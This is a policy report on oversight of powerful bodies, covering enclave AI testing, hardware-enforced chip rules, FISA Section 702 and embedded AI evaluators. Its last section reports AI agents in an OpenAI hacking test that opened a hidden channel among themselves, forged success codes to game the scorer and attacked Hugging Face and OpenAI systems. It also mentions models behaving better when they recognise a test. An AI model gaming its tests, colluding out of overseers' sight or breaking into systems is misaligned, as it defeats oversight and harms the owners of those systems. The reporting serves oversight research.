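The arrangement also protects the two parties from each other, but it doesn't include the public. After the Gemini test, the public learned how the method worked but not how the model performed. The participants wrote the technical report themselves, and half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. They describe the main weaknesses frankly, but no independent team has published a check of the test. The two sides could agree in advance to publish a score along with the attestation report. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes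 public logs of attestations that let auditors check later which code ran on a given day. With such a log, outsiders could confirm which program produced a score without seeing the questions.

### Use in late 2026

Double-blind testing does not appear to be routine anywhere. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, under voluntary agreements that support testing in classified environments. Under these agreements, clearances and contracts protect secrets. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined in March on ways to test AI systems while keeping data confidential. NIST, CAISI's parent body, says the work will inform voluntary standards.

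AI labs have shown more commercial interest in using enclaves to protect customers' prompts, as OpenAI is doing with private inference, than in using them for outside testing. The same hardware could serve both purposes, so this interest could make outside testing easier.

Legal agreement and code review were the slowest part of the Gemini test, according to Trask, Messing and colleagues. Standard contracts and a program that many testers had already approved would speed this up. Testers would still have no right to examine a model if its developer refused, because the developer's consent is one of the two approvals this design requires.

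The US government has also become less open about what its tests measure. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article, cites an Axios report from August that the government would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing. The list of companies covered and the testing criteria would both be secret. A government that used an enclave could publish both and still keep dangerous test questions secret.

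## AI chips that enforce jointly agreed rules

Enclave tests cover one model at a time, and only when its developer agrees. Countries that wanted to limit dangerous AI development together would need evidence about everything their rivals trained, and no government wants to hand over such records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting the evidence from the chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are security devices built around AI chips. They could prove to outsiders how someone had used the chips and, if governments wanted, block uses that broke agreed rules. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

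Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record the work, encrypt the results and sign statements about them with a secret key. If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would erase the key and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The designers want these sensors to be self-contained, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

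The device could work in two ways. With verification only, the chip runs whatever its owner likes, and the owner decides whether to give anyone a signed statement about what it ran. With enforcement, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks its rules. For example, it might block the training of a large model that had not passed a safety test.

Neither version can detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip cannot distinguish a search for software flaws meant to repair them from one meant to exploit them. FlexHEGs could do more against misuse by controlling where powerful models run. A developer could encrypt a model so that it worked only on approved devices with the model's safeguards switched on. A foreign government could then use the model privately on its own machines, but could not copy it or remove the safeguards. If that access really were irrevocable,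 an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could not end it.

### Counting the computing in a training run

Regulators often treat the number of calculations used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how guarantee processors could count these calculations. Suppose a developer has promised to use fewer than 10 units of computing (one unit is 10²⁵ calculations) and trains a model on three chips, A, B and C.

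1. The developer switches all three devices off and on again, which clears their memory. Each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. Chip A does 4 units of work and sends its results to B. A's guarantee processor encrypts them and attaches a log that reads "A: 4".
3. Chip B does 3 units. Its guarantee processor sends the results back to A and on to C, with the log "A: 4, B: 3".
4. Chip C does the last 2 units and finishes the model. Its log now reads "A: 4, B: 3, C: 2".
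5. C's guarantee processor adds up the entries, gets 9, and signs a statement that this model took fewer than 10 units.
6. An inspector checks the signature. The inspector learns that the developer kept its promise, but not that the total was 9 or how the chips divided the work.

The log lists each chip separately to avoid counting work twice. If B had sent back only a running total of 7, A would have added its own 4 again and reached 11, which is over the limit. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes such chips exchange.

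The two sides would have to agree on the limit beforehand, because an inspector who could demand statements about any limit could ask about 8 units, then 9.5, and soon work out the real figure.

The developer could also cheat by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data, which would reset the count of calculations to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or that the devices could accept only data that had existed for some months. With a limit of 10²⁶ calculations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take about two and a half years, so the wait would delay cheating but not prevent it. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

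### Who signs the rules

The most important question about enforcement is who can change the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes guarantee processors that accept new rules only if enough keyholders have signed them. The keyholders would probably be major states, and a group of smaller states could share a key.

Suppose seven countries each hold a key and a new rule needs five signatures. Any five can impose a rule on all the chips, including those in the two countries that refused to sign, and any three can block a rule. As with Clipper, this protects people only if the keyholders are independent.

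Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority could act against one member, for example by slowing down the type of chip that one country mostly uses or by pressuring a leading country to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, so their basic design requires every keyholder in a small group to sign.

Vetoes can also leave the other keyholders with no power. If a rule needs five of seven votes, a state needs three votes to block it alone. If the United States and China each negotiated three votes, everyone else would share one, and that vote would never change the outcome. The two governments would control the system, because together they could pass any rule with six votes and neither could reach five without the other.

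The voting system also needs protection. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change who can sign future updates and how many signatures those updates need. Five of the seven states could use such an update to remove the other two permanently. The designers could require all seven signatures for these changes, but they would have to put that requirement in software that five signatures could not replace. Any one state could then block a change to the signing rules, even a sensible one.

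### Deadlock and coercion

Owners could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. To prevent this, each set of rules in Aarne and Petrie's design expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip locks if its owner has not installed a valid replacement. Expiry makes a veto much more powerful, because three of the seven keyholders could stop every chip in the system by vetoing the replacement. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could gain enormously by stopping everyone else's.

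As a remedy, Aarne and Petrie propose a separate vote to extend the existing rules. If an extension needs few signatures, it is hard for signatories to force concessions by refusing to sign. But a small group could then publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly signing an extension of the old one for its own hidden data centres. The table shows the options when new rules need five of seven signatures.

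| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusers who can stop all the chips | Signers who can secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

A simple majority of four is a reasonable compromise, and Aarne and Petrie give a majority as their example. Chips could also report which rules they were running, but a government could hide chips and claim to have lost them.

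A state with one key could use threats to win other keyholders' votes. It would have to pressure four of them to impose a rule, but only two to block one. Smaller countries that depend on a powerful neighbour for trade or defence might find such pressure hard to resist.

A deadlock would do less damage if expired chips fell back on a basic set of permissions. Small groups of chips could still run anything, and larger groups could run models already approved as safe. A hospital could keep using its AI system while governments argued about new training runs. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. If the permissions were irrevocable, nobody could repair a security flaw in them without the chip owners' cooperation.

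Aarne and Petrie also mention the opposite view, that one state should be able to halt AI research everywhere because the risks fall on everyone. This is easier to defend if the halt applies only to research and leaves existing services running, but it would still give the most cautious or most hostile keyholder great power over the rest.

### The country with the factories

Keyholders can control the chips only if the factory builds them correctly. The manufacturer installs the list of keyholders during assembly, so a government that controlled the assembly line could add its own key or make chips without a guarantee processor.

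Aarne and Petrie propose posting inspectors from each major bloc at the factories and having someone other than the manufacturer test the chips. Customers would receive chips at random, so nobody could steer a doctored batch to a chosen buyer. Inspectors would also examine a random sample in detail, perhaps one device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of the sample including at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it had altered only 100, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing secret training runs than model theft, because a secret run would need many altered chips, while a thief might need only one to extract a powerful model.

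Rival blocs could instead each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would run only when both processors agreed. Neither bloc could then secretly permit something the other had forbidden. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. Either bloc could also sabotage the chips by making its processor disagree.

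A country with its own chip factories could also leave the agreement by gradually going back to ordinary chips, which a country without factories cannot do. Aarne and Petrie note that no country can yet make the most advanced chips alone, so the others would have some leverage.

Aarne and Petrie also argue that leaving the agreement would often be a bad bet. In their model, staying is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. If the race resumes, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. A state that leaves with a probability p of winning has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × p, which is less than 1 unless p is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%. The result therefore depends on how badly governments want to win, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather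 lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes leaving more tempting than the model suggests.

### How much of this exists

A complete flexHEG was still a proposal in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne described an early prototype that took detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Some of the other parts were available separately. Enclaves could already sign records of the software they ran, and engineers had published open designs for security processors. IBM and another company sold tamper-resistant enclosures with the highest American security rating, but these were for small cryptographic devices, and an enclosure for AI chips has to let out far more heat. Nobody had yet built software that could reliably check complicated AI work against a rule, and no international body existed to oversee the factories.

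Petrie and Aarne thought an independent project could produce a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. If the devices fitted easily onto existing chips, deployment could begin in two to four years. If manufacturers had to build them into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. The designers were aiming for 2027, in time for a wave of data centre construction, which was optimistic even by their own estimates.

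### Chip location checks

Checking where a chip is requires much less new technology. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The check works only while the chip's secret key stays inside it, because another machine with the key could answer in its place.

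Checking a chip's location by measuring the delay in its communication with a server usually reveals only which country the chip is in. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG could also contact the server anonymously, measure the delay, and sign a statement that it was somewhere in the permitted area.

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited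 users.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster had nothing in writing. But The Standard reports that Nvidia has since decided to require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, which makes the association's objection look weak.

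In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate had put the act in its annual defence bill and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. By early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final version. Congress still had to pass the bill.

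The case against remote shutdown is much stronger than the case against location checks. A chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to turn it off. A remote off switch would attract hackers and hostile governments, much as a store of escrowed keys would. Foreign customers would also have good reason to avoid a chip that another country could disable.

### The American rule on remote access

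The United States can already restrict who uses advanced chips abroad without special hardware. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting computing power in foreign data centres, which Chinese companies had done to get round limits on buying chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already provide such companies with significant computing power have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

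The rule also gives American suppliers a reason to ask data centres about their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use.

One government wrote these rules and can change them. They took effect on 19 November, before the 60-day public comment period had ended. WilmerHale also questions whether the department had the authority to issue all of them. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed. American courts and legislators could still overturn the rules, but countries such as Malaysia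 and Brazil, whose data centres the rules affect, have no vote on them.

Under a five-of-seven system, the United States would have needed four other keyholders to agree to such a rule. This would be fairer to the countries affected, but it is also why the United States might refuse to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries behind in AI could offer the leader concessions, but the United States would have to value those more than the power it now uses alone.

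### Who could capture the system

A government that controlled the rules on AI chips that can block computations could use the chips to stop a dangerous training run, hold back a foreign competitor or prevent its critics from running their own models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use caps and licences built into chips to halt the training of more powerful AI everywhere. It is meant to operate under international rules, but the chips would work the same way for a government that took over the licences.

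The designers of flexHEGs accept that the technology has significant potential for abuse. They would publish the designs so that anyone could look for hidden functions, and let experts check randomly chosen chips against them. These measures would help guard against a secret backdoor, but they would not stop the keyholders from openly adopting an abusive rule.

The proposal would also limit the system to specialised AI chips, leaving out personal devices. The rules could be designed so that they can only be loosened, which would stop anyone from adding restrictions later but would also stop governments from responding to a newly discovered danger. David Dalrymple, who proposed the original idea, wanted the first rules to forbid certain later ones, such as a requirement to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably could not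 do this. Programmers would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, and the people writing the rules might not want to limit themselves.

Requiring signatures from several states is the designers' most important safeguard. It works well against one state acting alone, but less well if the states share an interest. Governments that distrust each other might still all like the power to restrict what their citizens compute. Aarne and Petrie mention that large companies might negotiate votes, but companies have interests of their own. Courts or elected parliaments with separate keys would be a better check on governments, as long as the governments did not control them too.

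Aarne and Petrie suggest that licences to keep a chip running should be valid if any one major state signs them. A company would then lose the use of its chips only if every major state refused to sign, so one that had angered its own government could get a signature from another. An attacker could also get a signature from whichever state was friendliest.

The designers finally reply that governments will control AI anyway if they come to think it is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that flexHEGs could make this control more private and more widely shared. The November rule supports the first claim, but the second depends on governments giving up power later. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that starts with commercial security and American export controls, and gives other countries a say only once major governments see a need to cooperate. By then the United States might have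 controlled the devices for years.

Using the devices only for verification avoids much of this danger, because nobody gets a switch that controls other people's chips. Aarne and Petrie think relying on verification alone would probably also make an agreement more stable. If one side broke the agreement, the others could respond at once, whereas under enforcement a state that had secretly escaped the rules could get ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Verification alone would not stop a terrorist group or a government that was willing to be caught. A chip's owner could also refuse to provide a statement, but a government could make refusal a crime.

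## Court and board oversight of US foreign intelligence surveillance

Cryptography and special chips limit what a powerful body can do. An older approach is to give the body its power and appoint others to watch it. The US has tested this approach since 2008 under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Section 702 is not an AI programme, but like misuse monitoring, it lets a central body look through private messages to prevent serious harm. It relies on a court, auditors, an oversight board and Congress to stop that body from looking for anything else.

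### How the oversight works

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, describes most of the court and board oversight of foreign intelligence surveillance in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the programme. They submit the categories of information they want, such as terrorism, and the agencies' procedures for choosing targets, handling messages and searching them.
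2. The court consists of eleven federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. It compares the procedures with the law and the Constitution, and considers how well the agencies followed the previous ones. It can approve the programme for up to a year, limit it or end it.
3. Analysts then choose targets without going back to the court. A target must be a foreigner, reasonably believed to be abroad, who is likely to have information in an approved category. The Justice Department later reviews each choice made by the National Security Agency (NSA).
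4. Americans who write to a target have those messages collected too. The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to its open national security investigations, about 3% of the total.
5. An FBI employee who wants to search the messages for an American needs specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence. The employee must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, but not from a judge.
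6. The Justice Department audits every such search within 180 days, and an FBI auditing office checks them as well. The government reports the violations it identifies to the court and to Congress.
7. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency, studies the programme and publishes its findings. Congress has to renew the law every few years or it expires.

Under Section 702, the court approves the rules but not the individual targets. The agencies had about 350,000 targets under that section in 2025, compared with 606 under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause against each target.

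### The court's record

From 2023 to 2025 the court issued six orders on the yearly requests, and ODNI identifies one of them as a denial. In February 2025 the court rejected a plan to collect information about drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not explicitly require information about an American to be necessary for foreign intelligence, and not merely related to it. The government rewrote the procedures and got approval seven weeks later, so the new collection went ahead with stronger protection for Americans.

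The court has also criticised procedures it had approved. In 2018 it found that the FBI's search procedures, as the FBI applied them, violated both Section 702 and the Constitution. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) explains that the FBI had repeatedly made improper searches and kept inadequate records of its searches for Americans.

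### The improper searches

Early reviews of the FBI's searches found few problems, but from about 2016, Justice Department lawyers saw a sharp rise in improper searches. Some employees fundamentally misunderstood the rules. Many of the improper searches came from "batch jobs", which run many search terms at once, so a single mistake can produce many violations.

The Record reports that the FBI searched for defendants in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, for information about the 2020 George Floyd protests and for a member of the House Intelligence Committee. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups say the FBI also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Senior FBI officials blamed confusion about the rules, according to Wikwiand's wiki article *FBI Section 702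 query violations*. But the same system would also let staff search for protesters and donors deliberately.

The overseers took years to correct this. After the 2018 ruling, the FBI began requiring written justifications, and in 2020 the attorney general ordered it to set up the auditing office. The Justice Department still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021. Searches improved only after the FBI changed its systems, training and approval rules again in 2021 and 2022, at least five years after the rise began. Slow reporting of violations caused some of the delay. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's report, which found that the FBI's lawyers and the Justice Department's overseers disagreed about basic definitions. Poor communication between them substantially delayed reports to the court.

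### How much of the fall was real

The published number of FBI searches for Americans then fell by more than 99%, according to figures from The Record, ODNI and the official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
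| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

These figures count each search term once, however often the FBI used it. An older method also counted repeats, and Wikwiand gives that method's totals as 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022. The newer method gives a 2022 figure about 41% lower for the same searches. The change of method does not explain the drop from 2021 to 2022, because the number fell by at least 94% under either method.

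Batch jobs are a more serious complication because the FBI counts every term in a batch as a search for an American if any one of them concerns an American. A batch of 50 terms with one American in it therefore adds 50 to the total. Running fewer very large batches would lower the total a great deal while sparing relatively few Americans from searches, which may explain some of the fall after 2021.

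Other changes reduced the number of searches. FBI searches used to include Section 702 messages by default, but employees now have to select them. A 2024 law made this opt-in setting compulsory, required approval for every search for an American, and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

Some of the searches no longer being run may have been useful. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they feared employees were not running searches that they should. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment for mistakes among the possible reasons.

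The fall was also limited to the FBI. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used or approved 7,724 terms for searching message contents for information about Americans in 2025, up from 3,755 in 2023. FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects also rose, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. That figure alone doesn't show whether the FBI was investigating these people or trying to protect them, for example from foreign hackers.

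### The searches nobody counted

The recent totals leave out some searches. For example, an analyst can open all of a foreign target's messages and then filter them to show only those exchanged with one American. The totals don't count this filtering, although the analyst sees the same messages as if they had typed the American's name into a search box.

The FBI had a tool like this, called the "participants filter". According to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați*, a Romanian summary of *Wired*'s reporting, the Justice Department told the court in February 2025 that searches made with the filter had not been properly counted. The FBI switched it off in March 2025 and later restored it with changes the Justice Department had approved.

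On 17 March 2026 the court ruled on such filters more broadly. The ruling is secret, so the public knows about it only through the press. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites reports that the court treated narrowing the results to one American as a search for that person. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of collection. The Justice Department reportedly appealed.

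The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, concludes that the 2025 search counts for the FBI, NSA and CIA are all incomplete. If the press reports are right, 7,413 is a minimum, and outsiders cannot tell how far it is from the true number. The government's claim that 98.9% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules can also cover only searches the FBI recorded. Auditing the records twice doesn't solve this problem. Two auditors who each independently miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1%, but neither can find a search that is not in the records.

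The inspector general credits the oversight system with exposing the earlier violations and prompting the reforms. He found that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier appeared to have ended, though he had only one year of evidence since the 2024 law. PCLOB's staff reached a similar conclusion. Critics answer that the court learned of violations late and mostly from the government, and that it renewed the programme anyway. The number of foreign targets grew by 30% between 2023 and 2025.

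There is good evidence that oversight reduced the searches overseers were counting, but much weaker evidence that it can find searches the agencies have defined as something else. Self-reporting has some value, since the Justice Department did report the first filter to the court. But the department also approved the modified version, which made it a poor judge of whether that version followed the law.

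The government also missed its deadline for telling the public about the March ruling. The 2024 law gave it 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the ruling or publish a summary. By 27 October it had done neither, and it was asking Congress to renew the programme. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. If the government had legitimate secrets to protect, it could have published a summary instead of the ruling.

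### Who controls the overseers

Several of the bodies that watch the agencies depend on the same president who directs them.

| Overseer | Main power | Who appoints or employs its members |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | Limit or end the programme | The Chief Justice |
| Justice Department | Audit searches and report violations | The president |
| FBI auditing office | Audit searches | The FBI |
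| PCLOB | Publish findings and advice | The president, with Senate approval |
| Congress | Change the law or let it expire | Voters |

PCLOB is meant to have five members. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, and the board had too few members to hold a vote. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were illegal, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July while it considered the government's appeal. In April 2026 the board's report still listed Williams as its only member.

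The board's staff published the April report under a policy for periods without enough members, and noted that the board had not voted on it. They judged that the 2024 reforms appeared to be working. Their summary cited the court's favourable opinion of March 2025 as support, although the court had already issued its newer, more critical ruling. In 2023 the three Democrats had formed the majority that recommended court approval for FBI searches about Americans. With them gone, the board had no majority to repeat that recommendation before Congress voted on renewal.

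The inspector general found that the FBI's auditing office had consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025, its staff learned that the office would become part of another FBI division and lose its assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned the next month.

The court was better protected because the president cannot dismiss its judges, and its March 2026 ruling suggests that it remained willing to criticise the agencies. But it still relied on the agencies to tell it what they were doing, so the government could weaken it by withholding information, without dismissing any judges.

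### A warrant for each search

For almost two decades, some members of both parties have wanted a judge to approve each search of collected data for an American. This would require an outsider's decision before the search instead of an audit after it. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, told Congress in January 2026 that agencies should not need a new warrant to search information they had already lawfully collected. PCLOB's staff also said that searches for Americans had helped stop threats to human life.

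The fall in searches makes a warrant rule more practical. Requiring a warrant for every search would have meant about 8,000 applications a day in 2021, compared with about 20 at the 2025 level. The Record reports that about 28% of searches in 2025 returned anything, so requiring a warrant only to read the results would mean about 2,000 applications a year, or roughly six a day. Congress could also exempt emergencies and searches meant to protect the person named. A warrant rule would not cover filters unless the law counted their use as a search.

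### The failed renewal

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years. In April 2026 the administration asked for another 18 months without changes. Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, reports that the House of Representatives rejected a five-year deal with some reforms, and that 20 Republicans then helped block the 18-month version. Congress passed a short extension instead.

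On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. The bill's limited reforms included approval by lawyers and prison sentences of up to five years for misuse, but no warrant requirement (KIOS, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026). House leaders had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. Congress then passed a 45-day extension (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

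On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, 218 to 198. Democrats would not support it while Bill Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, was acting director of national intelligence. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

Collection continued after the lapse because the court's March 2026 order allows it until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case communications companies began refusing to cooperate.

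An expiry date is a strong check because legislators can let a law lapse by withholding their votes, without having to prove a violation. In this case the court's approval outlasted the law by nine months, which weakened the check considerably. Congress could avoid this by making the approval expire with the law.

*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in late November the top Democrats on both intelligence committees were pressing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met in January. One of them, Senator Mark Warner, thought renewal would have to be part of a larger bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Reform groups objected that this would deny Congress a separate vote on warrants. The other top Democrat, Representative Jim Himes, had warned administration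 officials that if they waited until 2027, Congress would pass "a very different 702".

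## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The surveillance court learned of violations mostly from the agencies it oversaw. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal models, records or staff. This evaluator can look for problems without waiting for the company to report them. Anthropic and OpenAI both let embedded evaluators in during autumn 2026, but on different terms.

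### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. By then the developer has trained it for months, saved many intermediate versions (checkpoints) and perhaps used it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the last checkpoint is inadequate. First, some of the worst risks arise during internal use, when the model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

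Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that outsiders assess whole training runs. They would examine the checkpoints, the rewards that shaped the model and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo intends to sell or supply such assessments, so it has an interest in the proposal being adopted, but the July attack on Hugging Face supports the proposal.

Tests of a finished model are even less informative about power. They can show what the public could do with the model, but not whether executives keep a version without safeguards, who else may use it, or what they use it for. Forethought worries about this kind of exclusive access. Evidence of it would be in access records, internal messages and employees' memories.

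METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, had started evaluating AI inside companies before the summer. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the text a model writes while working through a problem.

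### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face began in ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from the non-profit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

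OpenAI had intended to keep the agents in the test apart. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, these agents found they could leave one another messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the codes that proved success, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject a forged code. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

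The investigators could establish that motive because they had the agents' chains of thought from about 1,300 runs. Nobody could have found it by questioning a public model afterwards.

OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions in scope for the investigation. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the affair. The investigators could not query the internal model most involved, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them more data each time.

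To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and each transcript was extremely long. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test the proposed remedies, could take weeks or months.

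OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. They said the report noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its need to be invited back was a more serious pressure. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from admitting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. A tax inspector doesn't have this worry, because a company can't refuse an inspection.

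### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI and committing the company to embedding independent evaluators. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

More than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations then signed an open letter on the terms they thought necessary. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to:

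- use evaluators that they do not own or govern, with which they have no other significant business, and whose pay does not depend on the findings;
- admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree;
- let evaluators publish their findings and speak directly to the board, with time-limited redactions for a few purposes such as security and privacy;
- protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding over unwelcome findings;
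- give them the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump had presented. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that the accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that the evaluators' funding, level of access and reporting structure remained unsettled. A company could therefore honour the accord while doing much less than Altman had promised.

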